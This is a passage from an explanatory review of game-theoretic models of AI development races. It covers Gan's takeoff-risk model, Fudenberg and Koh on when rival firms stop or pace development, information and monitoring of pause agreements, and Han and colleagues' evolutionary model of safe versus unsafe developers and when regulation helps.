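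Anything else that makes labs hurry will therefore look like competition for the prize. For example, Gan assumes that labs discount future income by about 3 percent a year. If they discounted it by 1 percent a month, the contest would account for 72 percent of the difference between the two hurdles under Gan's formula, instead of 94 percent. National pride or a founder's impatience would also inflate the contest's share.

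The contest's share of the extra risk also depends on which of the two forces is removed first. Racing adds about 69 percentage points to the chance of catastrophe, bringing it to 75 percent. Removing the contest first lowers the chance to 12 percent, so the contest seems to explain 91 percent of the increase. If each lab is first made to count all the danger it adds, the chance falls to 33 percent, and removing the contest after that explains only 39 percent of the increase. The forces multiply each other, because for a lab that bears only a third of the danger, the total danger must be three times as large to outweigh the prize. Since the effect depends on both forces, no single figure can divide it between them, though Gan reports an average of 65 percent for the contest.

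Most of the main inputs are judgments, not measurements, taken from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. They include the 18 months, the 75 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed, and a 40 percent chance under strict regulation, which Gan uses to estimate how effective safety research is. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75, a common rule lowers it to 3.8 percent, and the contest's average share of the difference falls to 44 percent.

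If the risk from a full-speed takeoff is below about 12 percent, the prize for winning no longer explains the assumed speed. A month of delay then reduces the danger so little that labs would go faster than that even if speed didn't help them win. Gan cites surveys in which the median AI researcher puts the risk at 5 to 10 percent, though those figures aren't specific to a full-speed takeoff and so might be too low for this purpose. If the people running AI labs hold similar views, the model can explain why they hurry without a prize.

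Labs' choices also depend on the speed of progress. If the takeoff period at full speed is shorter than about 13 months, labs don't choose the assumed 50 percent at any contest strength. If the contest strength instead stays the same, labs go at the highest speed the model allows when the takeoff period is 9 or 12 months.

Some results hold under most of these changes. When Gan varied the inputs one at a time, with the chance of catastrophe at full speed no lower than 25 percent, removing the contest first always closed at least 69 percent of the gap between racing and a common rule. This is much stronger evidence for the direction of the result than for any particular figure, such as 69 months.

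### Do more competitors make a race more dangerous?

All three models usually give the answer yes, but they describe different ways of adding a competitor:

| Model | What stays the same when a competitor joins | Effect on the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | The range of possible capabilities | Usually rises, but can fall when teams know only their own capability |
| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | The industry's total resources | Rises |
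| Gan | Each lab's computing power | Rises in the cases calculated |

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, each new team might be exceptionally skilled. When weak teams are the ones that take risks, adding teams can therefore reduce the risk, because a larger field is more likely to include a strong team that can win safely. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, a new firm adds no resources to the industry, and the harm comes from how firms divide the existing resources.

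In Gan's main version, labs devote 11 percent of their computing power to capability research when there are two of them, 50 percent when there are three, and 95 percent, the maximum, when there are four or five. The chance of catastrophe is 53 percent with two labs, 75 percent with three, and 81 percent with four or five. This version assumes that the industry's total danger at a given research share is the same however many labs there are, so the whole increase comes from labs choosing to go faster. If each new lab instead adds its own danger, the competitive pressure peaks at three labs, and each lab may slow down as more join. The total risk still rises in Gan's calculations for one to five labs, because more projects could go wrong.

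Polborn (2025), who also co-wrote the AGI model, reached the opposite conclusion with a different model. In his model, the danger comes from having at least two competitors, and only the most reckless one determines which outcomes are possible. Additional competitors make everyone less reckless. A merger that reduced five firms to two would therefore increase the danger, whereas in the main versions of the other models it would reduce the danger.

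Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, found that firms release AI too early when being first brings a large advantage, and that this is more likely when their technologies are similar. But firms may also wait for a rival to try the technology first and reveal its dangers. Too few firms then enter the market, and encouraging more to enter could be an improvement.

A regulator considering a merger between AI companies would therefore need to know what will happen to their chips and staff. If the merged company keeps them all, the model with a fixed pool of resources applies better, and it predicts a shift towards safety. If the merger closes a project and its resources leave the industry, Gan's version in which each lab poses a separate danger fits better. There, going from four labs to three removes one source of danger but gives each remaining lab slightly more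 reason to hurry.

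## Models of whether rival developers can stop or slow down together

In the AI race models so far, developers choose a speed or level of safety once, so they can't slow down, see whether their rivals follow, and speed up again if those rivals don't. Real companies watch each other constantly, and a firm might be willing to stop if it could count on its rivals to stop too. Fudenberg and Koh study this possibility in *Racing to Ruin*.

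### How far two firms go before they stop

In their model, two firms start level and advance at the same speed until they stop for good. Each firm's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. The hazard rate of a disaster depends only on the more advanced firm's technology. A disaster would end all profits. Once both firms have stopped, the danger is over and they keep earning from the technology they have built.

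Suppose one firm has stopped and the other is deciding whether to continue development for another month. Continuing would raise all its future profits by some percentage, but it could also cause a disaster that wipes them out. The firm therefore continues as long as the percentage gain exceeds the chance of disaster during that month. In symbols, the condition is (1/π)(dπ/dt) > λ(t), where π is the firm's yearly profit, t its years of development and λ the hazard rate.

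Suppose the firms split a fixed yearly profit in proportion to e^(0.2t), where t is the number of years each firm has spent on development. A firm that is one year ahead gets 55 percent. The hazard rate is 0.02t a year, so it reaches 2 percent after one year and 10 percent after five. Development doesn't increase the total profit, so if the firms could decide together, they would stop at once and face no danger.

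In this example, a firm's percentage gain from continuing is 20 percent a year times its rival's share of the profit. When the firms are level, each has half the profit and so gains 10 percent a year, and the hazard rate reaches that level after five years. At that point, a firm would want to stop if its rival just had, so each can stop knowing that the other will see it and follow. Fudenberg and Koh show that the firms don't continue past five years in any equilibrium.

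The time at which the last firm stops also has a lower limit. That firm has the least to gain from continuing when its rival stopped at the start, because a weak rival has little profit left to take. Even then, it goes on for about 3.4 years, until its rival's share has fallen to 34 percent and the gain and the hazard rate are both just under 7 percent a year. The firms can't both stop earlier, since either would do better by going on alone. The last firm therefore stops between 3.4 and 5 years, with a total chance of disaster between 11 and 22 percent.

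In this example the range can be narrowed further, because neither firm wants to stop before five years. If one firm stops after two years, the other goes on to about four and gets 60 percent of the profit. If the first firm waited another month, its rival would delay its own stop by at most ten days. The first firm always gains more from the extra month than it loses from those ten days, so it keeps going. Both firms stop at five years with half the profit each, the same share they began with, after running a 22 percent risk of losing everything. In contests where a small lead brings a much larger share, one firm may stop early and leave the other to go on alone.

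A more dangerous technology can lead to less total risk. If the hazard rate rises twice as fast, the firms stop after two and a half years, and the chance of disaster falls from 22 to 12 percent. But this depends on the firms knowing the danger. If the hazard rose at the original rate but both firms believed it rose half as fast, they would go on for ten years, and the chance of disaster would be 63 percent.

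It also depends on the danger ending when the firms stop. If a finished technology stays dangerous, firms bear the existing hazard whether or not they stop, so only a further increase in the hazard can deter them. Fudenberg and Koh point out that a uniformly higher hazard then prolongs the race, because firms that are already likely to lose everything have less to protect.

### When a firm can't see that its rival has stopped

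Fudenberg and Koh next suppose that each firm learns that the other has stopped after a random delay, rather than immediately. During the delay, the firm that stopped loses ground to its rival, and the rival's work could still cause a disaster that ruins both. If the delay is long enough, each firm prefers to race for as long as the other does. Racing forever is then an equilibrium, in which disaster is certain.

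In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, if we take the unit of time to be a year, a firm's own work raises its profit by 50 percent a year and its rival's work lowers it by 25 percent. The hazard rate is 1 a year, so a disaster comes after one year on average. Firms discount future profits by 10 percent a year. Because the hazard rate is twice the rate at which a firm's own work raises its profit, firms that could see each other stop would both stop immediately.

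Here racing forever is an equilibrium only if the news takes more than 15 years on average to reach the rival. The threshold is this high, even though disaster would strike soon, because a safe future is worth ten years of current profit, while racing forever is worth only 1.2 years. Even a 6 percent chance that the rival notices before the disaster makes stopping worthwhile.

With faster news, the race ends, but both firms may hold out for a while because each would still like the other to stop first. Fudenberg and Koh find that, under some further conditions, this carries the technology past the earlier upper limit by an amount that shrinks roughly in proportion to the delay in news.

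### How much a firm must trust its rival

A firm may also suspect that its rival will never stop, whatever happens. Fudenberg and Koh call such a rival "crazy", though one that sincerely dismissed the danger would behave in the same way. Trust, in this model, is the probability each firm gives to its rival being rational. In the same example, with an average delay of two years, there are three levels of trust:

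- Below about 9 percent, every equilibrium is a race to disaster.
- Between about 9 and 17 percent, rational firms may all stop immediately or may never stop. Each will stop if it expects a rational rival to stop at the same moment, but neither will go first.
- Above about 17 percent, a firm gains by going first if its rival would otherwise hold out. Two rational firms are then less likely to race forever, and at 50 percent trust the chance is at most 4 percent.

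These thresholds are low because a safe future is so valuable in the example. They mark the point at which a firm is willing to stop, but stopping doesn't prevent disaster if the rival is one that never stops. A rational firm that stops at 10 percent trust will therefore usually fail to prevent it.

Faster news of whether a rival has stopped can at first make an agreement to stop harder to keep, then easier as the news gets faster still. Suppose trust is 10 percent and the firms have agreed to stop today. A firm could keep working until it sees that its rival has stopped, and the sooner it would see this, the less risky it is to wait. The table gives a rational firm's expected payoff from each course of action, in years of current profit. In the first two payoff columns, a rational rival stops today; in the other two, it stops only after seeing the firm stop.

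| Average delay | Stop today as agreed | Wait for news of the rival | Go first | Never stop | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two years | 1.67 | 1.60 | 0.99 | 1.18 | Rational firms may stop together or never stop |
| One year | 1.67 | 1.75 | 1.13 | 1.18 | Every equilibrium is a race to disaster |
| Six months | 1.67 | 1.87 | 1.29 | 1.18 | Going first pays if the rival is holding out |

If news takes two years to arrive, keeping the agreement is slightly better than waiting. If it takes one year, waiting is better, so the agreement collapses, but the news is still too slow to make going first worthwhile. If it takes six months, a firm can go first and expect a rational rival to follow soon enough.

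In this example, faster news does harm only if trust is between about 7 and 12 percent. If a pair of firms has more trust than that, better information never removes its chance to stop. The range could be wider in other circumstances, but the example is better evidence that the effect is possible than that it is common.

### Slowing down to the pace of safety research

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms can change their speed at any time, from a complete pause to full speed, so a pause need not be permanent. A safety threshold rises at a fixed rate as researchers learn to handle more capable systems. There is no danger while the more advanced firm is at or below the threshold. While that firm is above it, both firms are in danger, even if they pause. "Pacing" means advancing only as fast as the threshold rises.

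Suppose the threshold rises at half the firms' full speed and the hazard above it is constant. At full speed, a firm's own work raises its profit by 20 percent a year, and its rival's work lowers it by 15 percent. Each firm's profit therefore grows by 5 percent a year if both race and by 2.5 percent if both keep to the threshold's pace. Because racing together adds 2.5 percentage points of growth, both firms prefer it if the hazard is below 2.5 percent a year.

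If a firm's rival always races, the firm can slow to half speed when it is ahead and avoid the danger until the rival catches up, but it gives up 10 percentage points of growth. It will do so only if the hazard is above 10 percent a year. Between 2.5 and 10 percent, both firms racing and both firms pacing are therefore equilibria, and neither firm can move them from racing to pacing by slowing down alone. At 6 percent, for instance, pacing is worth 13.3 years of current profit to each firm and racing only 9.1, if they discount the future by 10 percent a year.

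When the hazard is above 10 percent, pacing remains an equilibrium but always racing does not. Faster safety research can have the same effect without any change in the hazard, because firms then gain less by running ahead of it. If the threshold rises at 80 percent of full speed, the limits fall from 2.5 and 10 percent to 1 and 4 percent, so a hazard of 6 percent rules out always racing. However, Fudenberg and Koh show that if the hazard instead starts at zero and grows with the distance above the threshold, racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety research almost keeps up.

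Firms in the middle range can sustain pacing with the threat that if either breaks away, both will race forever. But this kind of cooperation isn't always safe, because under some conditions both firms can earn more by taking turns advancing beyond the threshold than by pacing. The example with a 6 percent hazard meets those conditions.

In the same example, two equally advanced firms won't pause once they are more than about 2.9 years of full-speed work above the threshold, even if they would have paced from the start. At that point the threshold would take 5.7 years to catch up, and they would be in danger the whole time. A company that supports slowing down "later, if it becomes necessary" may therefore find that doing so is no longer in its interest.

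### Hidden progress

AI companies often use their most capable systems internally before releasing them. To model this, Fudenberg and Koh add a fixed lag between developing a capability and deploying it. In their model, only deployment reveals the capability, brings in profit and creates danger. A firm can therefore break a pacing agreement and race unseen for the length of the lag. If the lag is one year and the threshold rises at half speed, the firm gains a half-year lead before its rival can respond.

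An agreement to pace development can withstand more secrecy when the danger is greater. In the running example, pacing is sustainable with a disclosure lag of up to about 11 months if the hazard is 3 percent a year, and up to about seven years if it is 6 percent. Above 10 percent, it is sustainable with any lag, because racing ahead is too dangerous to be worth the lead. Below 2.5 percent, it is not sustainable even with immediate disclosure.

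Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators could work inside AI companies and report on unreleased systems, as the research organisation METR has done in a pilot assessment. This could make pacing possible where secrecy had prevented it, but companies might still choose to race. Racing remains an equilibrium of the model however short the lag.

### Knowing how strong a rival is

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, open information usually raises the risk, and the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues allow for luck. In their model, state 1 wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−m(k₁ − k₂))), where k is a state's capability minus its safety level and m is the race's decisiveness, or how much a lead matters. A lead of 0.1 gives a 65 percent chance of winning when decisiveness is 6 and an 88 percent chance when it is 20.

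In one of their calculations, for two very hostile states, the effect of information also reverses at a decisiveness of about 6. If the states know each other's capabilities, rather than only their own, the race is safer below that level and more dangerous above it. States that know they are close cut safety heavily when a tiny lead decides the race, but have little reason to when luck matters more. If each state knows only its own capability, most of the danger comes from weak states, which respond less to changes in decisiveness.

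This suggests that openness about capabilities is most useful early in a new field, when nobody can predict which research will succeed. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite the atomic bomb as evidence that decisiveness can change. Physicists published important work on nuclear fission before the war. Once a bomb looked feasible, American scientists began to conceal their results, and the US government spent heavily to develop it quickly.

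They also use historical cases to illustrate the effect of information, with mixed success. In the late 1950s Soviet leaders exaggerated their stock of long-range missiles, and the US Air Force believed it was far behind. The United States then built missiles quickly, and by the time it learned the truth in 1961, it had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4. This fits the idea that a state takes risks when it thinks it is weak. But the United States went on to build more than 1,000 by 1965, although in the model a large, known lead should have calmed the race. The case also shows only how fast the two countries built missiles, not how much safety they gave up to do it.

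*Safety Not Guaranteed* presents a related model in which a lagging state may also hold back. If the state is only moderately hostile to the leader, or not very capable, it doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up.

### What rivals need to know to slow down

Transparency looks dangerous in some of these models and helpful in others, largely because the models cover different kinds of knowledge. A developer that learns its rival is only slightly ahead has a reason to cut safety and overtake it, but one that learns its rival has stopped has a reason to stop too. The models by Armstrong and colleagues and by Emery-Xu and colleagues cover knowledge of a rival's capability, in races where each side chooses once and can't respond to restraint. Emery-Xu and colleagues acknowledge that information would play a different role if the states in their model could make agreements.

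In practice, knowing how strong a rival is overlaps with knowing whether it is still advancing. A firm that can test its rival's systems every month will learn both. Inspectors could partly separate the two if they confirmed that nobody is running a large training project but kept the performance of each firm's systems confidential. Rivals would then know that a pause is holding, but would have less information about how easily they could win.

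Information must also arrive while a country or company can still act on it. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between two countries, one of which starts six months ahead. At first the follower would need 12 months of secret work to catch up with the paused leader, because it relies heavily on the leader's discoveries and now has fewer to copy. But both countries keep adding computing power during the pause, so after two years the follower would need less than six months.

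As this time shrinks, inspectors have to find a violation sooner, which costs more. In Gan's main example, after about 19 months the necessary monitoring costs more than the pause is worth. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to about 32 months, while doubling it makes the agreement unworkable from the start. These figures depend on assumed payoffs and costs. Gan counts only the resources that monitoring uses, but inspections can also expose military secrets. Coe and Vaynman argue that this is one reason arms control agreements are rare.

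## The evolutionary model of safe and unsafe AI development

In Fudenberg and Koh's models, each firm works out its best reply to everything its rival might do. Managers in a real industry may instead copy whoever seems to be succeeding, which takes far less reasoning than classical game theory assumes. Evolutionary game theory studies how strategies spread through such a population. John Maynard Smith and George Price introduced it in the 1970s to explain contests between animals, in which a successful strategy spreads because the animals using it leave more offspring. *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics* (Traulsen and Hauert, 2008) also describes a cultural version, in which people imitate those who do better.

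*To Regulate or Not*, which Han, Pereira, Santos and Lenaerts published in 2020, uses the cultural version of evolutionary game theory to examine when AI developers will cut corners on safety and when rules against it would help. The four researchers used theory because they had little data about AI races.

### One race between two developers

Two developers race to dominate some area of AI, such as self-driving cars. In each round, each developer chooses either Safe, which costs c and moves it forward one step, or Unsafe, which costs nothing and moves it forward s steps, where s is greater than 1. A developer that always chooses Safe finishes in W rounds, and one that always chooses Unsafe finishes in W/s rounds. The first to finish gets a prize, B. If they finish together, each gets half.

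The developers also earn money along the way. Each round's market is worth b, and they divide it in proportion to their speeds. With probability d, somebody finds out that a developer has been Unsafe, and it earns nothing in that round. A careful rival then gets the whole market. One developer's earnings from a single round are:

| | Rival is Safe | Rival is Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | π_SS = b/2 − c | π_SU = (1 − d)b/(s + 1) + db − c |
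| Unsafe | π_US = (1 − d)sb/(s + 1) | π_UU = (1 − d²)b/2 |

Suppose b is 4, c is 1, s is 1.5 and nobody detects unsafe work. Two Safe developers earn 1 each per round, while two Unsafe ones earn 2 each, because they divide the same market without paying for precautions. In a mixed pair, the Unsafe developer earns 2.4 and the Safe one 0.6.

Unsafe work can also lead to a setback, in which the developer loses everything it gained from the race, including the prize. The chance of a setback is p_r for a developer that is always Unsafe, and half of p_r for one that is Unsafe half the time. In the main version of the model, this risk is private, so a developer's setback doesn't take away its rival's gains, but the rival doesn't get the lost prize either.

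Each developer follows one of three strategies. Always Safe and Always Unsafe never change. Conditionally Safe starts with Safe and then repeats whatever the rival did in the previous round, like the strategy known as tit for tat. The paper gives these average payoffs per round for the developer in each row:

| | Against Always Safe | Against Always Unsafe | Against Conditionally Safe |
|---|---|---|---|
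| Always Safe | B/2W + π_SS | π_SU | B/2W + π_SS |
| Always Unsafe | (1 − p_r)(sB/W + π_US) | (1 − p_r)(sB/2W + π_UU) | (1 − p_r)[sB/W + (s/W)π_US + (1 − s/W)π_UU] |
| Conditionally Safe | B/2W + π_SS | (s/W)π_SU + (1 − s/W)π_UU | B/2W + π_SS |

The prize is worth more per round to an Unsafe developer because it arrives after W/s rounds instead of W. A Conditionally Safe developer falls slightly behind an Always Unsafe rival in the first round, which in this model is enough to lose the whole prize.

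Now let B be 10,000, W be 100, s be 1.5 and p_r be 60 percent. The prize is worth 100 per round to a careful winner and 150 to an unsafe one. Two careful developers therefore get 50 each from the prize. An unsafe developer gets 60 against a careful rival, which gets 0, and two unsafe developers get 30 each. These payoffs are the same as in the opening example of the two firms, where the chance of failure was only 40 percent, because the extra speed here makes up for the greater risk. Market earnings change the payoffs very little.

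### How a strategy spreads

The model has a population of Z developers, usually 100, who race against each other in random pairs. From time to time, one developer compares its average payoff with that of another and may switch to the other's strategy. The chance that it switches follows a formula called the Fermi function:

probability of copying = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(other's payoff − own payoff)))

The intensity of selection, β, measures how much payoffs affect whether one developer copies another. If β is 0, the chance of copying is 50 percent whatever the payoffs. If β is 0.1, the value in most of the paper's figures, a developer has a 73 percent chance of copying one that earns 10 more and a 27 percent chance of copying one that earns 10 less. *Stochastic Dynamics of Invasion and Fixation* (Traulsen, Nowak and Pacheco, 2006) took the formula from physics, where β corresponds to the inverse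 of temperature, so a "hot" population is one with a low β, in which developers often make the mistake of copying others that earn less.

Sometimes a developer tries a strategy at random, which is called mutation. Han's group assumes that this is so rare that each new strategy either takes over the population or dies out before the next one appears. At almost any moment, then, all developers use the same strategy. The important quantity is the fixation probability, the chance that a single newcomer's strategy takes over. For strategy A in a population that uses B, it is:

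ρ = 1 / (1 + x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ + … ), with Z − 1 terms after the 1

Here xⱼ = e^(−β(A's payoff − B's payoff)) when j developers use A. It is the ratio of the chance that A loses a user to the chance that it gains one. If both strategies always earn the same, every xⱼ is 1 and a single newcomer has a 1 in Z chance of converting everyone else, or 1 percent when Z is 100. With the payoffs 50, 60, 0 and 30, and β at 0.1, one unsafe developer among 99 careful ones has about a 65 percent chance of converting them all, while one careful developer among 99 unsafe ones has practically no chance of doing so.

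Strategy A is risk-dominant over B if A is more likely to take over a population of B than the reverse. In a large population, this is true when:

A against A + A against B > B against A + B against B

where each term is the payoff of the strategy named first. In other words, the risk-dominant strategy earns more when half the population uses each. In the example, careful developers would average 25 in such a population and unsafe ones 45, so Unsafe is risk-dominant.

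### Two thresholds in a short race

*To Regulate or Not* calls a race short, or "early", if the prize per round, B/W, is much larger than the market earnings, b. One can then ignore these earnings.

If all developers are careful, each gets B/2W per round. If all are unsafe, each gets (1 − p_r)sB/2W. They are better off careful when 1 > (1 − p_r)s, which means:

p_r > 1 − 1/s

Safety spreads only if it is risk-dominant. A careful developer gets B/2W against a careful rival and nothing against an unsafe one. An unsafe developer gets (1 − p_r)sB/W against a careful rival and half as much against an unsafe one. Safety therefore needs B/2W > (1 − p_r)(sB/W + sB/2W). Multiplying both sides by 2W/B gives 1 > 3s(1 − p_r), or:

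p_r > 1 − 1/(3s)

The same threshold applies to Conditionally Safe, which also loses the prize to an unsafe rival. If s is 1.5, the two thresholds are 33 and 78 percent, and they divide short races into three zones:

| Zone | Setback risk when s is 1.5 | Developers earn more if all are | What spreads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Innovation zone | Below 33% | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| Dilemma zone | 33% to 78% | Safe | Unsafe |
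| Compliance zone | Above 78% | Safe | Safe |

Han's group concludes that regulators need to restrain unsafe work only in the dilemma zone. In the compliance zone, developers become careful anyway, though encouragement might speed this up. In the innovation zone, enforcing safety would lower developers' earnings.

The dilemma zone contains two problems. Up to a risk of 67 percent, or 1 − 1/(2s), a developer gains by being unsafe even if its rival is careful, as in the opening example. Between 67 and 78 percent, a developer does better by being careful if its rival is careful too, so the problem is whether it can trust its rival. Unsafe work still spreads in this range because safety is the better choice only when most developers are already careful. At a risk of 70 percent, 82 percent of them must be.

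Safety is not guaranteed in the compliance zone. At a risk of 80 percent, safe developers earn more than unsafe ones only when they make up at least 43 percent of the population. If everyone starts out unsafe and β is 0.1, a single safe newcomer has less than one chance in a trillion of converting the rest. If β is 0.01, about one safe newcomer in 1,200 succeeds, compared with one unsafe newcomer in 10,000 in a safe population. Risk dominance shows which takeover is more likely, but not whether either will happen within a reasonable time. Even in this zone, an industry that starts out unsafe could stay that way for a very long time and might need regulation.

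### Why the advice changes in a long race

In a long, or "late", race, the market earnings outweigh the prize. With b at 4 and B at 10,000, a race of 100 rounds has a total market of only 400, but a race of a million rounds, the length in the paper's main long-race calculations, has one of 4 million. Being first hardly matters then, and neither does the extra speed. All developers do better safe if:

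p_r > 1 − (b − 2c)/(b(1 − d²))

Conditionally Safe is risk-dominant over Always Unsafe if:

p_r > 1/2 − (b − 2c)/(2b(1 − d²))

With b at 4, c at 1 and no detection, these thresholds are 50 and 25 percent, so their order has reversed. Between 25 and 50 percent, safety spreads even though developers would earn more if they were all unsafe. At a risk of 40 percent, for example, safe developers earn 1 per round, while unsafe ones would average 1.2. The paper therefore recommends promoting risk-taking in this range, for instance by monitoring developers less.

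In an article for a general audience, Han, Pereira and Lenaerts (2022) conclude that the races due to end soonest are the most important to regulate, and that a single rule for all AI races would work badly. In this model, however, whether a race is short or long depends on how the prize compares with everything the developers can earn before anyone wins it, not on the number of rounds alone. A ten-year race for an enormous prize could count as short, while a two-year race could count as long if the companies have large sales and little to gain from finishing first. A regulator would therefore need to forecast the size of the prize as well as when the race will end.

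The reversal also depends heavily on one entry in the payoff table. A Conditionally Safe developer facing an Always Unsafe rival is Unsafe in every round but the first, so under the model's own rule it should run nearly the full risk of a setback, but the table assigns it none. This makes little difference in a short race, where the developer earns almost nothing against such a rival. In the long race with a 40 percent risk, it earns 2 per round instead of 1.2. Correcting the entry raises the threshold for Conditionally Safe from 25 to 50 percent, and without detection the reversal disappears.

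Some of it can remain if the chance of detection is above about 18 percent. At some levels of risk, Always Safe then has an advantage over Always Unsafe even though developers would earn more if they all worked unsafely. Monitoring keeps developers from working unsafely in those cases, so less monitoring would raise their earnings.

### More developers and shared setbacks

With N developers in a short race, the lower threshold stays at 1 − 1/s, but safety spreads only if:

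p_r > 1 − 1/(N·H·s), where H = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N

If s is 1.5, this upper threshold rises from 78 percent with two developers to 88 percent with three, 94 percent with five and 98 percent with ten, and the compliance zone almost disappears. More competitors make the race more dangerous here too, because one unsafe developer can take the prize from all the careful ones, and a larger group is more likely to include one.

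Adding developers to a long race makes safety less profitable, because they divide the same market but each still pays the full cost of being safe. With five developers, a market benefit b of 6 and a safety cost c of 1, each developer earns 0.2 per round if all are safe and 1.2 if all are unsafe, assuming nobody detects unsafe work and nobody has a setback. Safety uses up most of their profit, so they would earn more on average by all being unsafe unless the risk of losing everything were above 83 percent.

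The paper's appendix also considers shared setbacks, in which a careful rival loses a fraction γ of its own payoff when an unsafe developer has a setback. In a short race this leaves both thresholds unchanged. The paper presents this as a sign that the results are robust, but the thresholds stay the same because the careful rival has already lost the race and has almost no payoff left to lose. In Gan's model, by contrast, a catastrophe at one lab destroys the stakes of all three.

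The appendix doesn't deduct anything when one unsafe developer's setback hurts another unsafe developer. That makes sense if the same event always ruins both. If their setbacks are independent and either one ruins both, each developer keeps its gains with probability (1 − p_r)². The dilemma zone then runs from 18 to 71 percent instead of 33 to 78, and the innovation zone shrinks by almost half.

In a long race, if careful developers share the damage from unsafe work, their payoffs fall and others have less reason to copy them, so unsafe work becomes more common. Han's group considers this an improvement in cases where unsafe work raises average earnings.

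The results also depend on the model's assumption that the prize disappears after a setback. Suppose instead that it went to the rival, as when customers abandon a failed product for a competing one, and that the two developers' setbacks were independent. With a 60 percent risk, a careful developer would get 60 against an unsafe rival instead of 0, and two unsafe developers would get 48 each instead of 30. Each developer would do best by choosing the opposite of its rival, and the population would settle at a mixture with slightly more than half careful developers. The range of risks in which everyone would do better if all were safe, but Unsafe is risk-dominant, would shrink to between 58 and 59 percent. The dilemma in short races therefore depends heavily on the assumption that a careful developer gains nothing from a reckless rival's failure. This is realistic for a disaster that ruins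 the whole industry, but less so for a faulty product.

### Whose welfare the model counts

The paper bases its advice on "social welfare", which it measures as the average payoff of the developers. The main text acknowledges that a setback might harm society as a whole and refers readers to the appendix. But the appendix extends the damage only to other developers in the race, so the calculation leaves out harm to customers and bystanders.

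This is a large omission for AI. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* points out that biased software for assessing defendants before trial is more likely to hurt the defendants than the buyer, and that future generations can't penalise a company for harming them. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists catastrophic risks from frontier AI development among possible externalities.

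Even modest harm to outsiders can overturn the case for promoting risk. In the long race with a 40 percent risk, each developer earned an average of 0.2 more per round when all of them worked unsafely. A developer loses 2 per round from a setback. If outsiders also lose 0.5, a quarter as much, their expected loss is 40 percent of 0.5, or 0.2, which cancels the whole gain. If they lose more than that, society does better when developers work safely.

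Outsiders can also benefit from speed, for example if an AI system helps patients sooner, and the model leaves out those benefits too. The advice to promote risk-taking could therefore be right in a particular industry, but the model shows only that risk-taking would benefit the developers.

Even for the developers, the innovation zone in short races depends on measuring payoffs per round. Finishing in 67 rounds instead of 100 makes the prize worth about 50 percent more per round. This measure is reasonable if the winner can immediately start another equally valuable race. If one counts payoffs per race instead, two unsafe developers divide the same prize as two safe ones but might lose it. They would be better off developing safely at any level of risk, and the dilemma zone would run from 0 to 67 percent.

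Most companies probably fall somewhere in between. Suppose a careful race takes five years, an unsafe one takes three years and four months, and developers discount future income by 3 percent a year. Finishing early then makes the prize worth about 5 percent more, so the innovation zone would end at a setback risk of about 5 percent rather than 33 percent.

### Do AI companies behave like this?

A developer in the model copies others because of their average results over many races. Companies also copy each other, but not always for this reason. Boeing copied Airbus with the 737 MAX years before anyone could compare how the two companies' aircraft had turned out.

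Average results also make rare failures easier to notice than they would be in practice. If each unsafe project has a 5 percent chance of failing, there is a 60 percent chance that none of the first ten will fail. Companies that copied the most successful projects would then have no sign of the danger.

The model seems best suited to fields where many small developers compete repeatedly, such as marketing software. It is less suited to a single race between a few large companies to build AGI, since they have no earlier winners to copy. Still, much of the dilemma zone doesn't depend on imitation. In a short race with s at 1.5 and a risk between 33 and 67 percent, being unsafe is the better choice whatever the rival does, so developers who calculated carefully would also choose to be unsafe.

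The range of strategies is also narrow. Fernández Domingos and Han note that earlier models often omit developers who start with Unsafe and then copy their rival, so they added this strategy when interpreting their experiment. Their version fitted people's choices best with weak selection and a mutation rate of 5 percent, which suggests the participants followed payoffs only loosely. Mutation that frequent would conflict with the 2020 paper's assumption that a new strategy spreads or dies out before another appears.

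All developers in the baseline model start with equal resources, so the only way to get ahead is to be unsafe. Suppose one developer is 60 percent faster than its rival when both are careful, and that unsafe work makes either of them 50 percent faster. The leader can then win while being careful, whatever the rival does. If its advantage were only 20 percent, a careful leader would lose to an unsafe rival. The size of the lead matters for much the same reason in Armstrong and colleagues' model when everyone's capability is public.

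In the evolutionary model, even a small speed advantage wins the whole prize because luck plays no part in the race. In the memoryless patent race, by contrast, a firm working at one and a half times its rival's rate won only 60 percent of the time. If AI research is similarly unpredictable, cutting corners gains a developer less than the evolutionary model assumes.

Unsafe work might not save time. Han's group acknowledges that detected failures could lengthen the race, for example by reducing people's trust in AI. They also leave for future work the possibility that reaching a goal such as AGI requires combining the results of several races.

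Nobody has measured s or p_r for AI development. In *Evolutionary game theory*, a later summary of the work, Han (2023) acknowledges that regulators would need to estimate both the risk and the gain from unsafe work, and that the data usually don't exist early in a technology's development. Small changes in either value can move developers into a different zone. If the setback risk in a short race is 30 percent and cutting corners makes developers 20 percent faster, they are in the dilemma zone, where the model's results support regulation. If cutting corners makes them twice as fast at the same risk, they are in the innovation zone, where its results count against regulation.

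## Networks, penalties, pledges and regulators in population models

In the baseline evolutionary model, developers meet rivals at random and can influence them only by example. Later models keep most of its payoffs but add fixed neighbours, penalties, pledges or regulators. Unless stated otherwise, the examples below use the short race from the previous section, in which unsafe work is 50 percent faster and has a 60 percent risk of a setback. In each round, two safe developers get 50 each and two unsafe ones get 30 each. In a mixed pair, the unsafe developer gets 60 and the safe one gets nothing. At that speed, the dilemma zone covers risks from 33 to 78 percent.

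### Developers who compete only with their neighbours

*Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2022) places developers on a network. Each developer races against its neighbours, adds up its payoffs from those races, and sometimes copies a neighbour that has earned more. A link between two developers could represent a market in which both sell.

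They first tried a square lattice, a grid on which each of 1,024 developers has four neighbours. The results were nearly the same as with random pairs, and giving each developer eight neighbours made no real difference either.

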